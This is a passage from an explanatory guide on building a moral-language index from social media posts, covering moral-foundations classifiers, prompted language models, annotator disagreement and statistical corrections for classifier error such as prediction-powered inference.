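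Neither model's scores for the race-war tweet are independent evidence of its moral content, because the tweet comes from the main corpus used to train such models. Mformer's dataset keeps every label that any annotator gave, so the tweet counts as an example of care and fairness. If the tweet was in the training portion, as nine in ten were, training pushed Mformer towards high scores on those two foundations and low scores on the other three. For MoralBERT, the same rule would make the tweet an example of harm, care and fairness.

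### Prompted language models

A large language model can label posts without further training. The analyst gives it the post and a list of moral foundations, and asks which foundations the post expresses. One prompt in *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) describes the model as an expert in moral psychology and requests a true-or-false answer for each of the five foundations.

Earlier researchers had asked a language model about each moral foundation in a separate request. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that asking about all of them at once works much better. When GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, classified Reddit comments, the change raised F1 from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for purity. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier finds most of the posts it should and rarely flags others. Adding definitions, worked examples,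 a request for reasoning or a word list did not significantly improve the results further.

This is probably because foundations tend to occur together, so knowing about one helps the model identify the next. To test this, Chen and colleagues went back to separate requests but told the model which of the other four foundations it had already found. That recovered most of the improvement.

Prompted models read a lot into a post. Skorski and Landowska describe a comment asking whether Emmanuel Macron should get rid of "the Algerian dictator". No annotator had found any moral language in it, but Claude Sonnet 4 marked care, fairness and authority, partly because the word "dictator" suggests people in need of protection. A model that treated the race-war tweet the same way might mark care because wars hurt people, fairness because the conflict is about race, and loyalty because someone is betraying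 the country. These three labels are guesses, but all are defensible, and two of them are labels that most of the annotators did not give.

Content filters can also distort the count by rejecting posts. In additional tests by Skorski and Landowska, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service rejected about 10% of the tweets as abusive or sexual, but filters affected less than 1% of the texts with the models they finally used. An analyst who drops the rejected posts loses some of the angriest ones, so a rise in anger could appear as a fall in the number of posts scored.

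### Who labelled the posts

Most of these tools depend on the same few collections of human labels. The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus has 35,108 tweets on seven topics: Black Lives Matter, All Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests over the death of Freddie Gray, the 2016 US election, Hurricane Sandy, #MeToo and hate speech. Hoover and colleagues trained 13 undergraduates at the University of Southern California as annotators, and at least three labelled each tweet. Ten of the 13 leaned liberal and two leaned conservative. On a questionnaire about their own values, scored from 0 to 5, they averaged 3.7 for care and 1.5 for purity, so the people labelling tweets for purity mostly gave it little weight themselves.

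The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus came from the same university. Trager and colleagues trained 27 undergraduates for two months and chose five to do most of the labelling, partly because their labels agreed well with those of the others. They too leaned liberal and came from richer families than the average American.

Both corpora oversample moral language because it was too rare in the original posts. Both teams used software to find posts that resembled lists of moral words, then deliberately included many of them. In the Reddit corpus, half the comments came from the 5% that most resembled these lists. The training data for a classifier built on these corpora therefore contains far more moral language than an ordinary feed, and the classifier's test results may not apply to ordinary feeds.

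### How far annotators agree

The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. A second version adjusts for how rare a label is and can give a very different result. For purity in the Baltimore tweets, kappa was 0.23 and the adjusted figure was 0.95. Purity was so rare there that annotators nearly always agreed it was absent, which raised the adjusted figure. When one annotator did see purity, the others often didn't, so the lower number is more relevant for counting purity posts.

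Agreement also depends on the topic. Kappa for loyalty was 0.64 in the Black Lives Matter tweets but 0.23 in the All Lives Matter tweets. (The published figures for the whole corpus are identical to those for Hurricane Sandy, which looks like a copying error, so it is safer to use the figures for the other topics.)

More training might raise agreement, but Hoover and colleagues warn against taking it too far. Their coding guide discusses a post that reads "Everything that is going on with abortion these days is reprehensible." From a secular liberal, this is probably a complaint about women's rights, which would be labeled fairness. From a conservative Christian, it is probably a complaint about abortion itself, perhaps on grounds of purity. The wording fits both readings, so a rule that always gave such posts the same label would raise agreement without making the labels more accurate.

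### Combining the labels

When annotators disagree, researchers have to decide which labels to treat as true. Hoover and colleagues count a label if at least half the annotators gave it. Under this rule, the race-war tweet is labeled only as harm, which two of its three annotators chose. Nguyen and colleagues count a label if even one annotator gave it, so the tweet would also be labeled as fairness. They argue that annotators are more likely to overlook moral content than to imagine it, and that a stricter rule would leave less data for training.

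The effect on the corpus is large. The table compares the two rules on almost the same set of tweets. The right-hand column adds the published counts for the two poles of each foundation. Some tweets have both poles and are counted twice, so the true figures for that rule may be lower.

| Foundation | Tweets where at least one annotator saw it | Tweets where at least half chose the same pole |
|---|---|---|
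| Care | 41% | up to 16% |
| Fairness | 36% | up to 18% |
| Loyalty | 31% | up to 12% |
| Authority | 33% | up to 9% |
| Purity | 22% | up to 9% |

With the same annotations, authority appears in a third of the tweets under the first rule but in fewer than a tenth under the second. It also goes from being more common than loyalty to less common. Merely requiring "more than half" of the annotators to agree, instead of "at least half", would remove about 1,800 labels from the election tweets, because those labels rest on ties, such as two annotators out of four.

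A classifier trained under one rule will appear inaccurate when tested under the other. A model that finds authority in 30% of tweets is about right under the generous rule but far too sensitive under the strict one. Published accuracy figures therefore mean little unless they are reported with the rule used.

### Do models miss less than people do?

Skorski and Landowska tried to avoid choosing a rule. They assumed that each post has a true label that nobody can observe, and that each annotator has their own unknown error rates. They then used a statistical model to find the combination of true labels and error rates that best explains all the annotations. Annotators whose answers fit the overall pattern have more influence on the estimated labels.

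Suppose 20% of tweets express fairness and, using invented error rates, that each annotator notices it in half the tweets that express it and wrongly reports it in 5% of those that don't. The odds that the race-war tweet expresses fairness then start at 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. One annotator reported fairness, which is ten times as likely if the tweet expresses it (0.5/0.05), so that answer multiplies the odds by 10. Two did not, and each of their answers multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. The final odds are about 0.69, so the tweet counts as 41% likely to express fairness rather than as a yes or a no.

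They applied this method to more than 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news passages, which nearly 700 people had given over 250,000 annotations, and estimated error rates for the language models Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. On average, the models missed 19.4% of the moral content (false negative rate), compared with 52.7% for human annotators. The models wrongly flagged 16.1% of the texts that lacked a given foundation (false positive rate), compared with 10.1% for humans.

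The rates behind these averages vary a lot. The table gives them for the Twitter corpus, with the percentage missed first and the percentage wrongly flagged second.

| Foundation | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 4 Maverick | Average annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 7.2 / 35.8 | 15.2 / 28.5 | 19.9 / 28.2 | 50.3 / 6.9 |
| Fairness | 9.3 / 25.8 | 28.6 / 8.7 | 22.8 / 11.5 | 43.5 / 6.2 |
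| Loyalty | 20.1 / 18.7 | 22.9 / 16.7 | 13.3 / 27.7 | 46.9 / 8.6 |
| Authority | 14.7 / 25.3 | 24.6 / 11.1 | 23.9 / 18.0 | 53.1 / 13.4 |
| Purity | 7.8 / 12.2 | 26.7 / 3.8 | 16.1 / 9.2 | 59.1 / 7.3 |

Claude found nearly all the care language but also reported it in more than a third of the tweets that had none. DeepSeek was much less likely to report fairness and purity. If an analyst switched models halfway through a series, the index would jump. The effect of classification errors on a trend depends on how common moral posts are.

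This study infers the correct labels from the annotators' own judgements, so it does not establish that the models are better than people at recognising moral language. The estimate that the average annotator overlooks half of all moral content comes from a statistical model of how annotators disagree, and no outside standard was used to check it. If most annotators missed the same kind of moral content, the method would treat their labels as correct.

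Each language model also affects the standard it is scored against, because Skorski and Landowska added it to the pool as an extra annotator. Its label can matter a good deal, since each post has only about three human annotators. In the invented example, suppose a model that catches 80% of fairness language and wrongly flags 15% of other posts labels the tweet as fairness. The odds that the tweet expresses fairness rise by a factor of 5.3, which raises the probability from 41% to 79%, and the model's label is then more likely to be counted as correct.

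Skorski and Landowska asked an independent expert to review selected posts where the models had found much more moral content than the annotators had, and the expert agreed with the models in most cases. One of their published examples advises someone whose cat has been stolen to call the police, and Claude marked it for care, fairness and authority. The annotators may have missed an appeal to justice and order, or the model may have mistaken practical advice for a moral statement.

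The models' advantage also shrinks when the task is only to separate moral posts from the rest. Skorski and Landowska measured this by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of moral posts and the share of other posts that were classified correctly. On Reddit comments, the average annotator scored 75% and the three models scored between 62% and 74%. An analyst who wants a single index of moral language, rather than one for each foundation, has less reason to prefer a model.

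### Tests on unfamiliar text

An index usually covers posts that no classifier has trained on, so performance on new material matters more than on the old corpora. The most recent classifier covered here is CHARM, from Fu and Rizoiu's *Less Is Moral* (2026). It adapts an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, using 30% of the training data from the Twitter, Reddit and news collections. It also uses about 3,000 tweets in four languages, which Trager, Vargas and colleagues (2025) published as *MFTCXplain*. Annotators marked hate speech in those tweets and highlighted the words that justified each moral label.

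CHARM learns from these highlights and from the hate-speech labels. It also uses a second theory, morality as cooperation, which divides morality into seven areas such as family, reciprocity and property. Although CHARM is the newest method, it scores these areas with a word list, the oldest method. This component seems to help, since F1 on a set of debate arguments fell from 0.54 to 0.43 when Fu and Rizoiu removed it.

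They tested CHARM on five kinds of text that it had not trained on. The table gives AUC, averaged over the foundations.

| Text | Number | CHARM | MoVa | Mformer | MoralBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate arguments | 320 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Rules of everyday conduct | 29,239 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Rules drawn from chatbot answers | 11,375 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Short descriptions of wrongdoing | 132 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
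| Brazilian Instagram comments | 5,040 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

CHARM beats the two older fine-tuned models on all five, but performs only about as well as MoVa, which is just a prompt given to a small model from 2024. Comparisons on the descriptions of wrongdoing are unreliable because there are so few of them. CHARM's F1 on them was 0.67 in the main test and averaged 0.54 across five splits of the data in a separate check.

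The paper's headline figures need careful reading. Its abstract reports an improvement of up to 15.3% on familiar kinds of text. That figure comes from news sentences, where CHARM's AUC was 0.83 and Mformer's was 0.72. The introduction reports up to 29.5%, based on MFTCXplain, where the scores were 0.79 and 0.61, but CHARM had trained on tweets from that collection and Mformer had not. On the main Twitter corpus, Mformer was slightly ahead, by 0.89 to 0.87. The abstract also reports that CHARM beat the trained alternatives on every unfamiliar dataset, but a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini did better on the descriptions of wrongdoing, with 0.92, and equalled CHARM on the chatbot rules.

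AUC also makes all these tools look better than they are, because it only measures whether they rank posts in the right order. When Fu and Rizoiu set cut-offs and counted labels, neither CHARM nor MoVa reached an F1 of 0.7 on any of the five. An index made by counting labels depends on such cut-offs.

### New topics, languages and cultures

A classifier can perform much worse after even a modest change of setting. Trager and colleagues trained BERT, a forerunner of today's language models, on the Twitter corpus. Its F1 scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.82 on other tweets and from 0.31 to 0.43 on Reddit comments. Both sets of labels came from the same university and were based on much the same theory, but the posts differed in length, date and subject, and the Reddit annotators used a revised list of foundations.

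The topic of a post affects scoring because moral meaning often attaches to names and slogans. Hoover and colleagues give the example of Freddie Gray, whose name probably has a different moral significance in a Black Lives Matter tweet than in an All Lives Matter one. A model trained on one set of tweets may therefore misclassify the other. They advise researchers studying a new topic to label some of their own posts and add these to the training data.

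Prompted models avoid some of this trouble because they don't depend on one set of labelled posts, but their accuracy depends on their size. When Trager and colleagues prompted two small open models on Reddit comments, the best F1 for purity was 0.21, compared with 0.51 for a BERT model trained on that corpus. The larger models that Skorski and Landowska tested did much better by the measure used in that study. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so an analyst should measure a current model's errors directly instead of relying on figures from 2024 or 2025.

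There is less evidence for languages other than English, and it is less encouraging. Trager, Vargas and colleagues prompted GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B to label tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese. F1 for the moral labels stayed below 0.35 in every language except Italian, where the best result was 0.44. The scoring was generous, since a prediction counted as correct if it matched any label a human had given.

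Language can't be the whole explanation, because the models did badly in English too. About half of the tweets were hate speech, which is hard to score, and only the Portuguese tweets had more than one annotator. In the other three languages, any disagreement with the single annotator counted as a model error. These scores show that the models often disagreed with one trained reader, but not how often a second reader would have done the same.

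Comparing cultures is harder still. The Portuguese tweets contained an unusual amount of language about loyalty and betrayal, but they date from the resignation of Jair Bolsonaro's justice minister. Almost anyone discussing a minister who breaks with a president will write about loyalty, so the language may reflect the event rather than Brazilian morality. To compare countries, an analyst needs posts about similar events, and annotators from each country who have labelled enough of the same material to show whether they use the labels in the same way.

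### Choosing a classifier

A fine-tuned model such as Mformer or CHARM is a sensible first choice for English tweets or Reddit comments about American politics, because it was trained on similar text. The analyst can also keep a copy of the model and get the same scores next year, which matters more for an index than a point or two of accuracy. A company can change or withdraw a commercial model at any time, and the analyst would then have to rescore the old posts to keep the series comparable.

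For an unusual topic, or for categories that the corpora don't cover, a prompted model is more promising. The analyst should ask about all the foundations in one request, record the exact model and prompt, and count refusals. An open model run on the analyst's own machine offers much of the same flexibility, and its scores stay the same. If the posts are not in English, local annotators should label some of them before the analyst chooses a tool.

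The choice of model also depends on which errors matter more. If the officer in the shelter town wants to find every resident who objects that the site is sacred, so that someone can reply, a sensitive model such as Claude Sonnet 4 is the better choice, because a false alarm takes only a minute to read, while a missed post leaves an objection unanswered. If the officer only wants to know whether such objections are becoming more common, a model that misses more of them may do as well, provided it misses the same share every month.

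Analysts should test even the classifier with the best published results on the posts that the index will use. Fu and Rizoiu did this before applying CHARM to tweets about COVID-19. Three people labelled 100 tweets without seeing the model's scores, and CHARM's average AUC against their majority vote was 0.84. This is good practice, but 100 tweets is a very small sample. If 5% of posts mention purity, 100 posts will contain about five examples, and even 400 only about 20. With 20 examples, a measured miss rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

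The officer would need several hundred labelled posts about the shelter, with extra examples of any rare moral foundation that matters to the decision. The annotators should include supporters and opponents, since they may read the same complaint differently. The officer should choose the rule for combining their labels before anyone runs a classifier, to avoid the temptation to pick the rule that makes the preferred tool look accurate.

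## Correcting a moral index for classifier error

An analyst can measure a classifier's false negative and false positive rates by testing it on a sample of local posts. A moral index, however, measures the share of all posts that contain a given kind of moral language. A classifier can label most posts correctly and still get that share badly wrong, because its false negatives and false positives rarely cancel out.

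### How errors distort the rate

Suppose an analyst wants to know how common authority language is. Call its prevalence *P*, the classifier's false negative rate *m* (for missed) and its false positive rate *f*. The classifier finds a share 1 − *m* of the posts that contain authority language and wrongly flags a share *f* of the posts that don't. The observed rate *O* is therefore

*O* = *P*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *P*)*f*.

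Skorski and Landowska estimated that Claude Sonnet 4 missed 14.7% of tweets containing authority language and wrongly flagged 25.3% of those without it. If 50 of 1,000 posts contained authority language, a model with those error rates would find about 43 of them and wrongly flag about 240 of the other 950. The index would be 28.3% instead of the true 5%, and only about 15% of the flagged posts would contain authority language.

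The trend in the uncorrected index is as misleading as its level. In the second row of the table, authority language doubles. In the third row, only the false positive rate changes, rising by 3 percentage points.

| Situation | True prevalence | False positive rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 5% | 25.3% | 28.3% |
| Authority language doubles | 10% | 25.3% | 31.3% |
| The classifier makes more false positives | 5% | 28.3% | 31.2% |

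Nobody could tell the last two rows apart from the index alone.

More accurate classifiers have a milder version of the same problem. If 5% of posts contain authority language, a classifier that misses 10% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest is right about 95% of the time, but it flags about 9% of all posts. False positives matter far more than misses when a kind of language is rare, because at 5% prevalence there are 19 posts without it for every post with it. Raising the false negative rate by 3 percentage points would lower the observed rate by only 0.15 points.

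Solving the formula for *P* recovers the true rate:

*P* = (*O* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*).

In the ordinary month, the corrected estimate is (0.283 − 0.253) / 0.6, or 5%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models. The correction magnifies errors in the estimated error rates, so getting *f* wrong by one percentage point here shifts the answer by about 1.6 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when the classifier is weak.

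The correction also assumes that *m* and *f* have not changed since the analyst measured them. In the third row of the table, an analyst who still believed that *f* was 25.3% would calculate a prevalence of 9.8% and report that authority language had almost doubled.

### Errors that cancel by accident

In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) tested three small open language models (Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5, each with about 7 billion parameters) for social-desirability bias, the tendency to give a respectable answer instead of an accurate one. The tests used six sets of labelled tweets and four styles of prompt. The table gives the results for hate speech with a plain prompt. Human labellers classed 43% of the tweets as hateful.

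| Model | Hateful tweets missed | Other tweets wrongly flagged | Estimated share of hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 43.0% |
| Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% | 70.6% |

Zephyr's estimate is exactly right only because its errors happen to cancel. Missed hateful tweets lower it by about 14 percentage points, and false positives raise it by about the same amount. The errors cancel only when 43% of the tweets are hateful. If the true share fell to 20% and the error rates stayed the same, Zephyr's estimate would be about 33%. An analyst who checked only the overall rate in one month would have missed this problem.

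On abortion, all three models shifted tweets towards neutrality. Humans had labelled 67.5% of 280 tweets as opposed to abortion, while Zephyr labelled 27.9% that way and the other two models 43.9%. No prompt fixed the problem for every model. Mistral's figure ranged from 37.1%, when the prompt stressed safety and fairness, to 53.9%, when the model reasoned before answering.

Kotte's error rates shouldn't be applied to today's much larger models, and the abortion result covers only one topic and one platform. The audit also can't show why the models erred, because they differed in both their training data and how their makers had trained them to behave. "Social desirability" therefore describes the pattern but is only a possible explanation for it. The finding that models can err in opposite directions on the same posts is more likely to last.

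### Why error rates drift

A classifier's false positive rate depends partly on the posts it is given. Suppose, with invented numbers, that among posts without authority language, a classifier wrongly flags 55% of those that mention the police or the council and 22% of the rest. If 10% of the posts without authority language mention the police or the council, the overall false positive rate is 25.3%. The council then schedules a hearing on the shelter, and people post about when it starts and where to park. The share mentioning the police or the council grows to 19%, and the false positive rate rises to 28.3%. That is enough to produce the false doubling in the earlier table, although the classifier is the same and people appeal to authority no more than before.

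The figures from Skorski and Landowska also vary by source. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged authority in 25.3% of tweets but 17.2% of Reddit comments. If authority were truly present in 5% of posts on each platform, the model would flag it in 28.3% of tweets and 20.5% of Reddit comments. Different people labelled the two collections, which may explain part of the gap. Still, an index that pools both platforms could fall simply because Reddit's share of the posts grew.

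Changing slang also affects the error rates. A classifier may miss a new insult that accuses someone of disloyalty, or keep counting an old slogan as moral language after people start using it as a joke. Missing the insult has little effect on the index while the insult is rare, but counting the joking uses of the slogan can quickly add false positives.

Model updates cause the most abrupt changes. Suppose 5% of tweets truly invoked authority. If an analyst replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with DeepSeek-V3, which wrongly flags authority in tweets less than half as often, the measured share would immediately drop from 28.3% to 14.3%. The analyst would know about that change, but Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) warn in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* that companies may change hosted models silently.

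### Prediction-powered inference

Because error rates drift, it is safer to measure the classifier's error again on the posts the index will describe. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a method, usable with any machine-learning system, that subtracts the measured error from the classifier's estimate.

1. The classifier labels all 40,000 and flags 28.3% for authority.
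2. The analyst draws 400 of them at random, and people label these without seeing the classifier's answers.
3. Among the 400, the classifier has flagged 115 (28.75%) and people have found 21 (5.25%). The classifier's rate is too high by 23.5 points.
4. The analyst subtracts this from the rate for all the posts, which gives 28.3 − 23.5 = 4.8%.
5. The margin of error combines the uncertainty in the 23.5 points with the much smaller uncertainty in the 28.3%.

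If the false positive rate rises next month, it will also rise in the new sample, so the subtraction will remove the added error. This works however biased the classifier is, provided that the human labels are correct, the analyst did not train the classifier on the 400 posts, and those posts come from the same population as the rest.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a version for labelled data from an earlier period. They used labelled images from 2013 to count plankton in images from 2014, when plankton made up a different share of the images. This version inverts a table of error rates, much like the formula for *P*, and so assumes that the classifier errs on plankton at the same rate in both years. That assumption is reasonable for plankton but poor for moral language, because people often change how they argue when they start arguing more.

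### Design-based supervised learning

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, designed a similar correction for social scientists. Its main practical advantage is that analysts can send some kinds of post to human readers more often than others, as long as every post has a known, nonzero chance of being selected.

The analyst first draws the sample and records each post's chance of selection, *c*, then divides all the posts into groups, often five. For each group, the analyst trains a small model on the human-labelled posts in the other groups, so that the model isn't tested on posts it has already seen. The model predicts the human label from the classifier's output and anything else that might help, such as the post's date or length.

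Every post then gets a corrected score. A post that nobody has labelled keeps its prediction, *g*. A post with a human label *y* (1 if it contains authority language, 0 if it doesn't) gets

*g* + (*y* − *g*) / *c*.

Dividing by *c* makes each labelled post represent similar posts that nobody read. Suppose the classifier flagged 11,320 of the 40,000 posts, people read 200 of those, and they found authority language in 30. The prediction for a flagged post is then about 0.15, and *c*, its chance of being read, is 200/11,320. A flagged post scores about 48 if a reader confirms it and about −8 if a reader rejects it. These scores make no sense for single posts, but their average across all 40,000 is an unbiased estimate of prevalence. The analyst can also use the scores in a regression, for example to compare regions or to test whether authority language rose after the hearing.

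Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. In one test of misinformation labels, a language model was right 77.6% of the time, but its estimate of prevalence was off by 9 percentage points. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in fewer than 1% of trials. With 100 human labels, the corrected estimate had almost no bias, and its intervals contained the true value 96% of the time. The typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone, so most of the improvement over the raw model came from the human labels.

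### What the classifier adds

A classifier may add very little when the kind of language being measured is rare and the classifier flags too many posts. The table gives the margin of error from 400 human labels, assuming that true prevalence is 5%, that the classifier has Claude Sonnet 4's error rates for authority, and that it has scored a very large number of posts. The margins come from the standard formulas for each method.

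| Method | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Inverting the formula, with error rates measured on the 400 posts | ±7.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference, original version | ±4.3 |
| Human labels alone | ±2.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference (tuned) or design-based supervised learning, random sample | ±2.0 |
| Design-based supervised learning, 200 flagged and 200 unflagged posts | ±1.7 |

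The first two methods do worse than ignoring the classifier, because its disagreements with the human readers, on about a quarter of the posts, add noise to the correction. *PPI++* (2023) describes the tuned version, which gives the classifier less influence when its predictions are poor. Here the tuning makes 400 labels about as informative as 437.

The classifier is more useful for choosing which posts people should label. Splitting 400 human labels evenly between flagged and unflagged posts gives about the same precision as labelling 600 random posts. A more selective classifier would also help. If it missed 10% of authority language but wrongly flagged only 1% of other posts, combining it with 400 random labels would give the precision of nearly 1,500 random labels alone. To measure a rare foundation, an analyst should prefer a classifier with few false positives, even if it misses more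 posts that express that foundation.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared design-based supervised learning with prediction-powered inference on four datasets. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. Design-based supervised learning was more accurate on average, but on a misinformation dataset it did worse than both prediction-powered inference and expert labels alone, and the researchers could not determine why.

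### How often uncorrected labels give the wrong answer

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often uncorrected model labels lead to different conclusions from human labels. They took 37 labelling tasks, including stance, hate speech and political framing, from 21 published social-science studies. They used 18 language models, each with several prompts, to produce 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses of the kind an index user might have, such as that a label is more common in one group of texts than in another. They ran each test once with human labels and again with each set of model labels.

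Labels from the best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time and labels from the smallest about 50%, compared with about 53% for random labels. Each figure is the average of two error rates. For GPT-4o, one of the best models, the labels showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where human labels showed none, and missed or reversed 36% of the differences that human labels did show. High accuracy did not guarantee correct conclusions. On one task, labels with an F1 of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Results close to the usual threshold for statistical significance were the least reliable.

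The study also shows how easily someone could cheat. By choosing among the models and prompts, a researcher could find at least one combination that produced a false difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, and could reverse 68.3% of the real differences. With 90 or more combinations for each task, some false results would turn up by chance, but a reader who sees only the chosen result cannot tell that it is one of them. Even using only the seven best models, a researcher could still find a false difference for about 70% of the hypotheses where none existed. An agency that publishes an index should therefore fix its model and prompt before seeing any results, and report every combination it tried.

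These results may not apply exactly to a moral index. The tasks didn't include moral foundations, and the models are now old. Baumann and colleagues also removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed. Annotators disagree a lot about moral language, so the error rates for a moral index could well be higher.

Their tests of remedies agree with the margins calculated above. With 100 human labels and no model, researchers found a false difference about 10% of the time, compared with at least 30% when they mixed human and model labels without correction. Design-based supervised learning also reduced false findings, but it missed real differences much more often, by 60 percentage points in some cases. Using 1,000 human labels alone gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%. A correction can't supply information that the classifier lacks, so a correctly calculated margin of error will sometimes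 be too wide to show a real change.

### How often to label new posts

Both methods assume that the labelled posts come from the population the index describes, so each figure an agency publishes needs human labels from its own period. Fang and colleagues advise dividing the human-labelled sample by time period when a study compares periods, and not using those posts as examples in the prompt. A monthly index therefore needs a new random sample each month. With 400 human labels a month, an analyst could detect a rise from 5% to 10%, since the margin of error on the change would be about 3.6 points, but not a rise from 5% to 7%.

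If three people each take half a minute to label every post, 400 posts take 10 hours of work in total. A monthly index that compares ten districts needs a sample of that size from each, which takes 100 hours a month. An agency that doesn't have the staff time should publish less often or for larger areas, instead of using one set of labels for a whole year.

Kotte suggests checking a model on 50 to 100 labelled posts before using it. That is enough to catch errors as large as those in the audit, but too few to detect the 3-point drift that looks like a doubling. Measuring a false positive rate of about 25% to within 3 points requires about 800 labelled posts that contain no authority language.

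The analyst should also label extra posts after a model update, a change in the search terms or an unexpected jump in the index. Rescoring a fixed set of old posts every month will show whether the model has changed. If those scores stay the same but the classifier does worse on the fresh sample, the posts have changed. Mixing a few old posts into each new batch for labelling will show whether the human annotators have changed their standards.

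### Wrong labels and missing posts

The formula for the observed rate also applies to human annotators. If Skorski and Landowska are right about how often the average annotator misses or wrongly reports authority language in tweets, that annotator would find it in about 15% of tweets when the true rate is 5%. Both correction methods would then converge on about 15%, with a margin of error that shrinks as the number of labels grows.

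*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) offers a partial remedy. Ordinary annotators label a random sample of posts, and an expert reviews a random part of that sample, perhaps concentrating on posts where the annotators disagreed. The method uses the expert's decisions to correct the annotators' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the classifier. In simulations and a test on Wikipedia comments, its typical error was 10–17% smaller than when the researchers used the expert's labels alone, provided the annotators' labels were informative. The result is still only as good as the expert's judgement. Chew and Williams define the truth as whatever label the review procedure would assign, which may be the only workable definition for moral language.

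Some disagreement between the model and the agreed labels comes from ambiguity in the task rather than model error. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, propose giving a second pair of qualified people the same instructions as the model and comparing how often each departs from the agreed labels. If the people depart about as often as the model does, the task is probably ambiguous, and tuning the model to match the labels more closely risks teaching it the annotators' quirks. For the shelter index, the analyst could publish two series, one counting posts that at least one annotator saw as moral and one counting only those that most did. If both rise, the trend doesn't depend on how the analyst settles the disagreement.

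Neither correction method can repair a biased choice of posts. Both estimate the rate among the posts the analyst collected, so if the search terms favour one camp's slogans, even a perfectly corrected rate will describe a sample that over-represents posts containing those slogans.

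## What moral words reveal about the person who posts them

Suppose every label is now correct, so the posts about the shelter labelled "loyalty" are exactly those that appeal to loyalty. One resident has written "We look after our own", and the council officer wants to know whether she values loyalty highly and whether she supports the shelter. The officer can't be sure of either from the label. To learn how well the label predicts either one, researchers need posts from people who have also answered a questionnaire, and few teams have collected both.

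### Moral words and moral values

The largest test of values is *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language* (Kennedy, Atari and colleagues, 2021), which recruited volunteers through yourmorals.org, a research website where visitors answer questions about their morals. The 2,691 people in the final sample completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and shared 107,798 Facebook status updates, an average of 40 each. The researchers tried to predict each person's five questionnaire scores from the updates, and tested the predictions on people whose data they had not used to build the model.

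Some of their models used only moral words from the original Moral Foundations Dictionary or its successor, while others used all of a person's language. The table gives the percentage of the variation in questionnaire scores that the best model of each kind explained. A model that predicted the average score for everyone would explain 0%, and a perfect one 100%.

| Moral foundation | Moral words only | All language |
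|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.8% | 8.8% |
| Fairness | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| Loyalty | 6.1% | 11.7% |
| Authority | 8.0% | 18.8% |
| Purity | 10.1% | 20.9% |

Concern for purity was the easiest to trace in people's language and concern for fairness the hardest, but even for purity, moral words are a poor guide to any one person. They explained 10.1% of the variation in concern for purity, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32. If the scores follow a bell curve, someone who used moral words to guess which of two random participants cared more about purity would be right about 60% of the time. For fairness the figure is 53%, barely better than the 50% expected by chance.

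The low figures are partly due to the questionnaire, since no model can predict the random part of a noisy score. Its internal consistency, which measures how closely answers to the questions about one foundation agree, ranged from 0.64 for fairness to 0.87 for purity. Correcting for this noise would raise the all-language figures to about 5% for fairness and 24% for purity. Purity would still be far ahead, and most of the variation would remain unexplained.

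Models that used all of a person's language did better for every foundation, because people with different values write about different things. Participants who cared more about loyalty wrote more about team sports and military service, and those who cared more about authority wrote more about family and social life. But once Kennedy and colleagues controlled for people's other moral concerns, neither group used more of the matching moral words. An index that counts loyalty words may therefore be a very poor measure of how much the writers value loyalty.

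Words for the two poles of a moral foundation can also relate in opposite ways to a person's concern for that foundation. People one standard deviation higher in concern for purity used about 42% more purity words, such as "sacred", but about 12% fewer degradation words. People more concerned with fairness used more degradation words. Many indices merge the poles, and so combine words typical of people who care a lot about purity with words typical of people who care less about it.

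The use of moral words can depend more on who is posting than on what they value. Women used care words more often than men, and the gap was more than three times the difference associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in concern for care. A rise in care language could therefore just mean that more women have joined the discussion.

These volunteers had sought out a website about morality and agreed to share their posts, and most were from Western countries. The word lists were also crude, so a modern classifier might find a stronger link. But results from Japan suggest that the link itself varies between populations.

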